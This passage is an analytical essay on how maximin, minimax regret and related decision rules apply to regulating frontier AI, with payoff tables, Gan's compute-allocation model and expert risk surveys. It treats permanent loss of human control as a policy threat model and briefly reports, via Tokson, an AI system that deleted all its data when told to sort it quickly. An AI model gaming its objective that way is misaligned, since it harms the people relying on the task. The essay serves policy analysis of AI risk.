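The verdict therefore depends heavily on which worst cases the government includes, and people disagree about these. Vredenburgh argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that many participants in AI safety debates consider too few of the ways an existential threat could arise. For example, she would count a widespread loss of human autonomy as such a threat.

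There may also be bad outcomes that nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses an argument by Grant and Quiggin about choices between a well-understood option and one whose results depend largely on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of only the known risks will make the less familiar option look better than it is. The argument supports a short pause, because people know more about life without the new system than about life with it. It gives less support to a long worldwide halt, which nobody has experienced either.

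### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

Few people defend maximin as a rule for all decisions. John Rawls, the philosopher best known for using it, called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He thought they could reasonably use maximin because their situation had three features:

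- They cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of them.
- They care very little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, compares such a situation to a "negative freeroll", a bet that people can lose but cannot really win.

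The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). In his example, which Sunstein quotes, the first option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the second will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should choose the second. If you knew that the $100 was almost certain, you might reasonably choose the first.

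Gardiner adds a fourth condition, that the threat must be realistic. When all four hold, people should take precautions against the worst case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sees buying insurance as an everyday example.

His principle fits Manson's three-part structure. The harm is an outcome people could hardly accept, the evidence has to show that the threat is credible but leave its odds unknown, and the remedy is the option with the least bad worst case. It is narrower than the strong precautionary principle because it applies only where people care little about what they give up. It also doesn't put the burden of proof on the developer.

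Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met his conditions. He argued that the world economy could manage the costs of stabilising emissions, though they are large. Sunstein doubts that anyone should care little about higher energy prices, unemployment and poverty, and thinks the example of modified crops already looks badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim to have captured people's intuitions about precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture them better, and that nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong.

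The plausibility condition seems to conflict with the assumption that officials can't judge probabilities, because dismissing a threat as unrealistic is already a judgement about its probability. Sunstein suggests that Gardiner must mean that people sometimes know a likelihood is trivial, even if they can't put a number on other likelihoods. This seems reasonable, since someone with no idea whether a new drug will cause liver damage can still be confident that it won't cause an earthquake.

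The threshold is harder to set. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. On this view, a threat of extinction should pass the threshold on weaker evidence than a threat to one company's customers. But officials would then need to compare probabilities, at least roughly, before using a rule meant for situations where they have no probabilities to work with.

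### Whether AI meets the conditions

The condition about unacceptable outcomes is the easiest to judge. A catastrophic AI scenario meets it, but a faulty loan model usually doesn't, so Gardiner's principle gives little guidance on most everyday AI harms.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the guaranteed minimum also has to be acceptable. Most people would probably accept life continuing as it is. Bostrom would be less content, since he compares humanity to a patient who will die without surgery.

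AI arguably meets the condition about probabilities, because there is no record of past cases from which to estimate them. The condition holds only partly for someone who can bound the chance of catastrophe, say between 1 and 20 per cent.

AI catastrophe narrowly passes the tests of credibility that courts have used, and the same tests apply to the disaster that a halt might cause. The table with three states better describes a pause by one country alone, but the table with two states may better describe the agreement with inspections between leading countries that Steel's condition seemed to allow.

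The most contested condition is that people care little for the gains. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A patient waiting for a treatment that AI might discover cares a great deal about those gains, as does anyone who believes Bostrom's figure of a 1,400-year life.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way around this, which it attributes to Aldred. People may value the gains and still think some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This is a natural view of extinction, but if a pause could also lead to extinction, it has the same problem Kaivanto found with protected values.

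A better answer is to look for a precaution that gives up less. In the two-state table, requiring safeguards instead of letting the company proceed loses 20 if AI is safe and avoids 940 of harm if it is dangerous. Ordering a pause instead of requiring safeguards loses another 80 if AI is safe and avoids another 60 of harm if it is dangerous. People who care little about losing the 20 may well care about losing the 80. Gardiner's conditions therefore support safeguards over proceeding much more clearly than they support a pause over safeguards, even though plain maximin leads to the pause. Whether AI meets the condition depends partly on which restriction the government is considering.

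### Tokson's argument for regulating now

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson, who proposed licensing for AI with Arbel and Lin, uses maximin to argue against waiting. He was replying to the computer scientists who write *AI Snake Oil*. They had argued that nobody can quantify the risk of extinction from AI well enough to base policy on it, and that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

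Tokson answers that their principle about freedom would invalidate much of existing law. Governments have dealt with climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact figures for the risks, although he accepts that the uncertainty about AI is greater. In such cases, he argues, policymakers can choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. If regulation would reduce a meaningful risk of catastrophe, they should regulate now instead of waiting until they can measure the costs and benefits. He called California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, a small step in the right direction.

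He also relies on a survey in which, he reports, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. If that figure is reliable enough to act on, the government hardly needs maximin. With a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, the expected payoffs in the two-state table are −10 for proceeding, 66 for safeguards and 0 for a pause, so the government should regulate with safeguards.

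If the 10 per cent is only a guess, the government has more reason to use maximin. But in the two-state table maximin favours a pause, which is far more than Tokson asks for. He can use maximin to justify safeguards instead if he admits that a pause might also lead to disaster. He would then also have to consider the worst cases of his own proposals, which his argument leaves out.

Tokson allows that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that AI's uncertain benefits probably outweigh its uncertain harms. This is sensible, but someone who strictly follows maximin could not accept it, because benefits in better outcomes don't change the worst case. His argument is convincing as a reply to people who treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, but the weak precautionary principle already supports that reply, and the argument is less convincing as a reason to choose one law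 over another.

### Sunstein's objections and replies

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule a "terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. (The journal's abstract has the milder "not a good idea".) But he found it attractive in four kinds of case: when the worst outcome is very bad and fairly likely; when it is very unlikely but so bad that removing it is still worth the cost; when the probabilities have fat tails; and when there is Knightian uncertainty.

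In the first two of these, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits may give the same answer, so maximin adds little. In the other two, maximin could change the answer, but Sunstein sees a problem if removing the danger would be very expensive or mean giving up very large gains. New technology may have a small or unknown chance of producing what he calls "miracles", which a regulator who considers only the worst case will ignore.

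By 2024 he was asking decision theorists for help with the problem, and he considered several objections to using maximin when the odds are unknown. One is that the rule is trivial. If people could pay $1 to remove a risk of catastrophe whose odds were unknown, they obviously should. The rule is just as obvious when two options have the same best case and one has a far better worst case. Rawls's conditions make maximin plausible, but they also seem to limit it to cases in which nobody would disagree with it.

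Sunstein largely accepts this objection. Real policy disputes are seldom so easy, because removing a danger nearly always requires some sacrifice and creates risks of its own. To rule out the worst case for every possible pandemic, a government might have to keep people at home indefinitely. Anyone who would use maximin when it means giving up something valuable has to drop the condition about caring little for the gains, and needs another argument for the rule. The rule still has some use in the easy cases, since governments do not always take precautions that require little sacrifice. Requiring a developer to report its test results may be one such precaution.

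Another objection, from economists who criticised Rawls, was that only a person with infinite aversion to risk would choose by maximin, since most people will accept a slightly lower minimum in return for a chance of much more. In an extreme example from Sunstein, one option has a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001 per cent chance of a terrible outcome. The other has a 60 per cent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 per cent chance of one just short of terrible. Someone using maximin would have to take the second option, which is absurd.

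He replies that the example includes probabilities, while defenders of maximin recommend it for cases without any, where people can't be accused of ignoring odds they don't know. The objection is more persuasive under bounded uncertainty. If officials know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, and still insist on removing it no matter what they must give up, they do look excessively averse to risk. His reply is therefore less useful to economists who think pure uncertainty is rare or impossible.

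### How much worse, and how much lost

The reply also leaves a problem that has nothing to do with odds. Sunstein asks his readers to choose between these two options without knowing any probabilities:

| | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10 | −5 |
| Option 2 | 15 | −6 |

Maximin favours option 1 because −5 is better than −6. Whether this is wise depends on what the numbers stand for. If the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters, and 15 is much better than 10, option 2 seems the better choice. If −5 is a serious injury and −6 is death, maximin is much more attractive.

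Sunstein applies the same thought to regulation. Suppose allowing a new technology, compared with banning it, could yield as much as $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose as much as $10 million. Under maximin, officials should ban it. He thinks that if a country can easily bear a $10 million loss, its officials might do better with the opposite rule, maximax, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

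His solution is to ask how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly, even if they know nothing about the odds. But they need to estimate how much better or worse one outcome is than another, not just rank the outcomes. This may be difficult when the outcomes are as different as a cure for cancer and the end of human control.

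Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option offers hugely larger gains, and following the rule does not itself lead to extremely large losses. These conditions are looser than Rawls's because they allow people to care about what they give up, so long as it is not enormous. Sunstein also worries that a society facing many possible catastrophes could spend so much on removing the first few that it could not deal with anything else.

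He finds some support for a middle position in experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, who asked people how a society should distribute goods. Most participants wanted the highest possible average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. A government could similarly rule out any AI policy whose worst case is below some floor, then choose among the rest on other grounds. In the three-state table, a floor of −100 would leave only safeguards and a floor of −50 would leave no options at all, so the government would need to justify its choice of floor.

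On Sunstein's view, eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing very large gains, and officials should keep the best cases in mind as well. But where a genuine catastrophe has unknown odds and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks that "it is reasonable to take strong protective measures". He includes AI among his examples, and he accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

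The two halves are compatible if the strong measures leave some worst cases possible, as safeguards do in the table. They are harder to combine if the measure is a long ban, which would give up the gains that Sunstein says are so large. His "so be it" is also easier to accept when the excess precaution is a few months of unnecessary testing than when it is a decade without new treatments.

Sunstein's reasoning supports acting first when waiting is imprudent, either because a regulator cannot count on the small, reversible trials that Guerreiro and colleagues assume or because the harm could come before anyone has learned enough to prevent it.

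### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) offers a rule between maximin and expected value. It gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would warrant, but still counts the better ones. An option with two outcomes is worth the worse payoff plus *r*(*p*) times the difference between the two payoffs, where *p* is the chance of the better one. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use *p*² instead. In the two-state table, using *p*² would make a pause best once the chance of danger exceeds about 35 per cent, compared with 57 under expected value, and safeguards better than proceeding above about 1 per cent, compared with 2.

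Buchak thinks people may reasonably differ in how cautious they are, but that anyone choosing for others without knowing their attitude to risk should assume the most cautious reasonable one. This applies above all to future generations, who cannot tell anyone what risks they would accept. She considers maximin itself unreasonable because it gives weight only to the worst outcome. Her later *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of caution supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown odds does.

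Her approach gives a reason for caution without ignoring forgone benefits, but unlike maximin, it requires at least rough probabilities. She also leaves open what to do when a policy might bring wonderful results for people alive now, who are willing to take the risk, and terrible results for people born later. Launching superintelligence early could be such a choice.

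## Minimax regret, or avoiding the costliest mistake

Maximin ignores the treatments and other gains people lose if a government pauses AI development that would have been safe. Minimax regret counts these losses and, like maximin, needs no probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage published the rule in 1951.

Regret is the gap between what an option yields in a given state of the world and the best that any available option would have yielded there. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is again the payoff of option *a* in state *s*, its regret in that state is

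*R*(*a*, *s*) = max over *b* of *u*(*b*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*),

where *b* can be any available option. The government works out the largest regret of each option and chooses the option for which this figure is smallest. The word does not refer to anyone's feelings. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, uses regret to measure how much worse a decision is because nobody knows the true state.

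In the two-state payoff table, a pause is best if AI is dangerous (0) and proceeding is best if AI is safe (+100). The regrets are therefore:

| | AI is dangerous | AI is safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Safeguards | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Pause | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Under minimax regret, the government should require safeguards, whereas under maximin it would pause. Safeguards are close to the best option in both states, though they are not the best in either.

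The size of the gains now matters too. Suppose safeguards always preserve four-fifths of the benefit of safe AI. If the full benefit is below 60, the government should pause. Between 60 and 5,000, it should require safeguards. Above 5,000, it should let the company proceed, because safeguards would give up more than the 1,000 that could be lost by proceeding.

Adding a state in which a pause leads to disaster changed the choice under maximin, but it doesn't change the choice under minimax regret. The largest regret of a pause rises to 1,100, while that of safeguards stays at 60. But if officials instead add a state in which AI is so dangerous that safeguards fail, safeguards have a regret of 1,000 and the government should pause. People who use minimax regret therefore still have to argue about which dangers are credible.

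### When the government should pause

The difference from maximin is clearest with two options. Suppose proceeding loses *L* if AI is dangerous and gains *B* if it is safe, while pausing yields 0 either way.

If AI is dangerous, the best available payoff is 0, so proceeding has a regret of *L* and pausing has none. If AI is safe, the best available payoff is *B*, so pausing has a regret of *B* and proceeding has none. The largest regret is therefore *L* for proceeding and *B* for pausing, so under minimax regret the government should pause only if *L* is greater than *B*. Under maximin it should always pause, because −*L* is worse than 0 however small *L* is.

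Someone who used probabilities would pause if the chance of danger were above *B* / (*L* + *B*), which is one half when *L* and *B* are equal. With two options and two states, a government that minimizes its largest regret therefore acts as if danger and safety were equally likely. People who think an AI catastrophe very improbable can fairly complain that this is far too cautious, and those who think it almost certain can complain that it is not nearly cautious enough.

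Manski gives a more general version for cases where the results of both options are uncertain. The largest regret of proceeding is the best result of pausing minus the worst result of proceeding, and the largest regret of pausing is the best result of proceeding minus the worst result of pausing. Suppose proceeding could yield anything from −90 to +100 and pausing anything from −50 to +20. The largest regret is 20 + 90 = 110 for proceeding and 100 + 50 = 150 for pausing, so under minimax regret the government should proceed. Under maximin it should pause, because the worst result of pausing, −50, is better than the worst result of proceeding, −90.

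### Forgone benefits as losses

Critics of strong precaution complain that it treats the harm a technology might do as a loss but the good it might do as optional. Minimax regret counts forgone good as a loss too, so the government compares the loss from a false alarm, *B*, with the loss from a missed danger, *L*, on the same scale. It also doesn't need Gardiner's condition that people care little about what they give up, which was the hardest one for AI to meet.

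This answers only part of the complaint. Castro and McLaughlin also think a catastrophe is very unlikely, and a government that uses no probabilities cannot take that into account. Someone also has to put a number on *B*. On Bostrom's assumptions about ageing, a launch risks 40 years of life to gain about 1,360 more, so a government choosing between launching now and never launching should launch. If it also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, *L* could easily be far larger than *B*.

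Under maximin, people can block a technology by inventing a catastrophe. Under minimax regret, they can also push one through by inventing an enormous benefit, because a promised cure for every disease raises the regret of pausing just as a predicted extinction raises the regret of proceeding. Officials who ask for a plausible mechanism before they count a danger should therefore ask for one before they count a benefit.

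### When officials know a range

Minimax regret can also be used under bounded uncertainty. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Manski and Jeff Dominitz describe a clinician who has to choose between monitoring a patient and treating the patient aggressively, knowing only that the chance of illness lies within some range. Under minimax regret, the clinician should treat aggressively if the middle of that range is above the probability at which the two options would be equally good.

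The same calculation applies to the training decision. Suppose the company puts the chance of danger at one in 10,000, its critics put it at one in ten, and officials can't rule out either figure. With a loss of 1,000 and a gain of 100, proceeding and pausing are equally good when the chance of danger is about 9 per cent. The midpoint of the range is about 5 per cent, so if these were the only options, the government should let the company proceed. If the critics' figure were one in five, the midpoint would be about 10 per cent and the government should pause.

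If safeguards are also an option, the largest regret across the range from one in 10,000 to one in ten is about 76 for proceeding, 100 for pausing and 20 for safeguards, so the government should choose safeguards.

These results depend only on the highest and lowest estimates of the risk. If a hundred careful researchers all estimated it at 2 per cent, the results would stay the same unless their work led officials to dismiss the extremes. Both sides therefore have a motive to defend extreme figures.

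### Manski's case for the rule

Manski's main argument for minimax regret resembles Kaivanto's complaint that the 5 per cent convention doesn't account for the consequences of being wrong. Manski adds that medical researchers usually accept a 10 to 20 per cent chance of rejecting a better treatment but only a 5 per cent chance of adopting one that is no better, and that the theory behind their tests doesn't justify the difference.

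He proposes judging a decision procedure by its regret, which is the chance that it leads to a mistake multiplied by the loss from that mistake. A false alarm and a missed danger then count equally if they are equally likely and cause equal losses. This serves much the same purpose as Kaivanto's cutoff for danger scores, but it doesn't require knowing the base rate of harm.

If Kaivanto's test has a discriminability of 1 and a missed danger is again 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff is −1.81 when the chance of harm is 1 per cent. A government using minimax regret instead sets the cutoff so that the share of harmless systems it refuses equals 1,000 times the share of harmful systems it permits. That cutoff is about −2.10, at which the government refuses 98 per cent of harmless systems and permits about one in 1,000 harmful ones. Kaivanto's formula would give the same cutoff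 if the chance of harm were 1.3 per cent.

This way of judging a procedure suits a regulator who must announce the pass mark before the test. It is more controversial when officials can see the score before deciding. Bayesians, who update their probabilities as evidence arrives, object that once officials know the score, they should ignore scores the system might have had but didn't.

Manski also argues that decision makers should often divide a population between two options instead of picking one. Suppose a health service is considering an AI system for reading X-rays, which would lose 90 per hospital if it is faulty and gain 100 per hospital if it works. If every hospital must make the same choice, the largest regret is 90 per hospital with the system and 100 without it. If the service installs the system in about 53 per cent of hospitals, regret averages about 47 per hospital whether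 or not the system works. Under maximin, no hospital would get the system.

The argument assumes that treating one patient does not affect the others. This assumption is reasonable for reading X-rays but wrong for a catastrophic AI scenario, because releasing a dangerous system to half the world would not halve the harm if it could spread to the other half.

In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Manski (2024) considers a choice closer to a pause. A government knows how well off people are now, on a scale from 0 to 1, but not how well off they would be under a new policy. It holds a compulsory vote in which each person votes for the policy that would be better for them. A government using maximin keeps the status quo whatever the result, while one using minimax regret adopts the new policy if its share of the vote exceeds present welfare.

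For example, suppose everyone's welfare is now 0.6 and 55 per cent vote for the change. Those in favour would end up between 0.6 and 1, and those against between 0 and 0.6, so average welfare after the change would be between 0.33 and 0.82. Changing could lower average welfare by 0.27, while not changing could mean missing a gain of 0.22, so the government should not make the change, despite the majority. If 65 per cent voted for the change, the government should make it.

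The better off people already are, the more support a change would need. This seems a sensible way to treat a gamble on AI, and it gives some weight to Bostrom's comparison with a patient who will die without surgery, since such a patient has little to lose. But Manski assumes that voters know which policy would be better for them, and nobody knows which policy on superintelligence would be.

### An option nobody would take

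The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the others, even if nobody would choose the new one. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

| | AI is dangerous | AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −90 | +100 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 |

The largest regret is 90 for proceeding and 100 for pausing, so the government should proceed. Now an official suggests a crash programme to rebuild hospitals, banks and power grids so that they can run without computers. The programme would yield +50 if AI is dangerous and −200 if it is safe. Its payoffs change the best result available if AI is dangerous from 0 to 50, which changes the regrets:

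| | AI is dangerous | AI is safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Pause | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Crash programme | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Under minimax regret, the government should now pause, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI and the programme itself has the largest maximum regret of the three options. Proceeding would beat either of the other options alone, but it loses when all three are available. Minimax regret therefore violates what decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

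Adding the crash programme to the table in the original example changes the choice there too. The largest regret of safeguards rises from 60 to 110, while that of a pause stays at 100, so the government should pause instead of using safeguards.

Not every silly proposal has this effect. If an existing option does at least as well as the new one in every state, adding the new one leaves the existing regrets unchanged, because it never raises the best available result. The crash programme matters only because it would be the best response to dangerous AI. Someone who maximized expected payoffs and was more than 80 per cent sure of the danger would choose it.

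Once the programme is possible, a government that proceeds and finds that AI is dangerous has missed a better result than before, so a defender could say that the new option is relevant after all. But this doesn't explain why the extra 50 should decide between proceeding and pausing when the government won't adopt the programme in either case.

Dominitz and Manski approach such objections differently, though they do not discuss this one by name. They want decision theory to improve the results of actual decisions, and unlike other theorists, they do not value consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. On this view, a government with a fixed list of options need not worry about what it would have chosen from a different list.

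The defence works if the list of options is fixed, but in politics it seldom is, because ministers, companies and campaigners can all add to it. A campaigner who wants a pause could propose the crash programme just to change the result. Officials can at least check for this by removing each rejected option in turn and seeing whether the choice changes. If it does, they should treat the result as a close call and look for other reasons to decide.

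### Regret over safety research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the rule to AI policy, though not to a choice between pausing and proceeding. It models one AI company that divides its computing power between developing more capable systems, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent. The company then takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI on the way.

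A regulator can move computing power into safety research as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late. The regulator has to set the three shares before it knows how safety research works.

Gan considers 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is less productive than expected, or what researchers learn is less useful for stronger models. In others, the danger continues after development ends, or safety research also makes the systems more capable. A policy's regret is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is than it would be under the best policy the regulator could have chosen if it had known which possibility was true.

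The policy with the smallest largest regret keeps 50 per cent of computing power in development and raises safety research to 14.5 per cent at customers' expense. Its results for five of the possibilities are:

| How safety research works | Risk at full speed | Risk under the policy | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 |
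| Also makes systems more capable | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| Also makes systems more capable, and grows with total computing power | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 |
| As expected, but full danger continues afterwards | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 |

The largest regrets occur when safety research also advances capability. Development then takes less time and customers lose less, so a regulator who had known this could have chosen a policy with more safety research without exceeding the limits. A regulator who does not know has to choose a policy that stays within the limits in all 13 cases. Finding out whether safety research advances capability would reduce the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, whereas finding out whether it is unproductive would not reduce it.

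These figures assume that customers can use all the computing power freed when development ends. If they can use none of it, the regulator should slow development as well, giving it 41 per cent and safety research 14 per cent. The largest regret is then 4.86 points.

A policy with no regret can still be extremely dangerous. In the last row of the table, the chance of catastrophe is over 99 per cent, but the regret is zero because no permitted policy would do better. Regret is also measured in percentage points, so reducing the risk from 99 to 98 per cent counts the same as reducing it from 50 to 49, even though the first change doubles the chance of survival. Gan acknowledges that a different measure of risk could rank the policies differently where catastrophe is almost certain.

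Regret here measures only the probability of catastrophe and leaves out forgone benefits. Policies must keep lost services and delays within set limits, but two policies with the same risk have the same regret even if one costs customers ten times as much. The balance between safety and benefits therefore depends on where the regulator sets those limits. Moving them can change the risk by far more than the 5.90 points that not knowing how safety research works could add. If safety research works as expected, raising the limit on lost services from 11.5 to 69.1 per cent lowers the risk under the best fixed policy from about 58 to 28 per cent. Gan's use of the rule therefore does not answer the critics of precaution as comparing *L* with *B* does. It also rules out a permanent halt, because every policy has to complete development.

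Most of the numbers are assumptions. The 75 per cent risk and the judgement that a stricter safety regime would reduce it to 40 per cent both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and uses that reduction to set how productive safety research is. Gan also tries a risk of 25 per cent at full speed, which falls to about 16 per cent when safety research is raised to about 15 per cent at customers' expense. The paper presents these results as consequences of its assumptions, not as estimates of the actual danger.

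### Surprises

Gan's regulator can list every way safety research might work. Dominitz and Manski have adapted minimax regret for officials who fear "unknown unknowns" and so can't make such a list. In their version, each state has a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how fully it belongs on the list of possibilities. These numbers are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. One extra state stands for everything nobody has thought of. The government multiplies each regret by its state's degree of membership and chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

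In the original two-state example, suppose the safe state has full membership and officials are unsure whether the dangerous state belongs on the list. Safeguards remain the best choice unless the dangerous state's membership is below 0.02, in which case the government should let the company proceed.

Dominitz and Manski find that the same weighting does not work for maximin. If every payoff is positive, multiplying by a membership close to zero gives a payoff close to zero, so an almost impossible state in which everything goes well can become the worst case for every option. Regret does not have this problem, because a small membership makes the regret small and so less likely to affect the choice.

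Officials have to set limits on how much better or worse one option could be than another in the unforeseen state. Suppose proceeding looks better in the foreseen states but could bring unpleasant surprises, while pausing is safer. Precaution then applies if the worst surprise from proceeding, multiplied by the membership of the unforeseen state, exceeds the largest weighted regret of pausing in the foreseen states.

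With payoffs of −90 and +100 for proceeding and 0 for a pause, the largest regret of pausing is 100. If an unforeseen state could make proceeding up to 1,000 worse than pausing, and that state has a membership of 0.2, the weighted regret of proceeding is 200. This is more than 100, so the government should pause. If the membership is only 0.05, the weighted regret is 50 and the government should proceed.

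This makes the argument for precaution against surprises more exact, but it requires two numbers that are hard to defend. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to assign a degree of membership to something they cannot describe, and they plan to study whether decision makers can do it. Their example is climate policy, where deep cuts in emissions are the safe option and gradual cuts could bring nasty surprises.

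A long halt on AI could also have unforeseen effects. If one of them could leave people 1,500 worse off than proceeding would, its weighted regret at a membership of 0.2 is 300, and the government should proceed after all.

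## Whether the danger can be given a probability

Theorists defend maximin and minimax regret mainly for decisions where nobody has a usable probability. Whether to use these rules or the weak principle's comparison of costs therefore depends heavily on how much anyone can know about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

The government in the training example doesn't need an exact figure, because safeguards have the best expected payoff in the two-state table whenever the probability is between about 2 and 57 per cent. Officials who knew only that it was between 5 and 30 per cent could require safeguards without narrowing the range further. But if they knew only that it was between 0.01 and 90 per cent, any of the three options could be the right one.

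### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Tokson was answering when he argued for regulating now, think the range is too wide to use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a figure to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers it includes. Nothing is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. People have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to judge whether developers will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

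A forecaster could also rely on a theory. Nobody has directly observed the largest asteroid impacts, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can use them to work out how often large ones should occur. AI progress depends on technology and politics, for which no comparable model exists.

That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good record is not enough reason here to trust a forecaster who can't explain her figure. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. A second also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, even when the chance is one in a million. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks 10,000-fold without anyone being able to tell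 from her record.

They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict freedom should have to justify their figures. This puts the burden of proof on the regulator, the reverse of the strong precautionary principle, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

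### Tokson's precedents

Tokson replies that an AI catastrophe would involve several events, each with precedents. AI already outperforms people in narrow fields such as chess. AI systems have also pursued goals in ways their designers did not want. One system, which had to sort data quickly, deleted it all. Since humans came to dominate the Earth's ecosystems, other, less capable species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. A forecaster can estimate the chance of each event and multiply the results.

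Multiplying the probabilities of successive events is sound if each estimate assumes that the earlier events have happened, but the errors multiply too. Suppose the chance that developers build a superintelligence is put at 20 to 80 per cent, the chance that it then has harmful goals at 10 to 60 per cent, and the chance that it then kills or permanently disempowers humanity at 5 to 50 per cent. The combined probability could be anything from 0.1 to 24 per cent. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates reached a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent from probabilities of this kind, but warned that "means are misleading" when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

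Some of the precedents are also stronger evidence than others. There is direct evidence that AI systems misbehave, but the extinction of island birds is weak evidence about how people would fare against a machine they had built and could study. Tokson accepts that history is an imperfect guide. He is right that a rough estimate can still be useful, but a range from 0.1 to 24 per cent includes the 2 per cent at which the government's decision changes.

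Even an accurate figure might not be the one officials need. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that policy requires an estimate of how much a measure would change the risk. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because developers make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of building a product. One expert's 10 per cent may assume strict regulation and another's may assume none. The government needs an estimate under each assumption, because the difference between them is what regulation would achieve.

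### What experts say when asked

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, which has questioned AI researchers since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the latest round went to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. They answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

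The main question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 round and reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a similar question. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. In it, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and a strong record in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade one another.

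| Who answered | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half from about 0 to 1% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25 to 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | Mean 18.3% |
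| Harvard audience, before the event | Much the same | 40 to 60% | Mean 50.5% |

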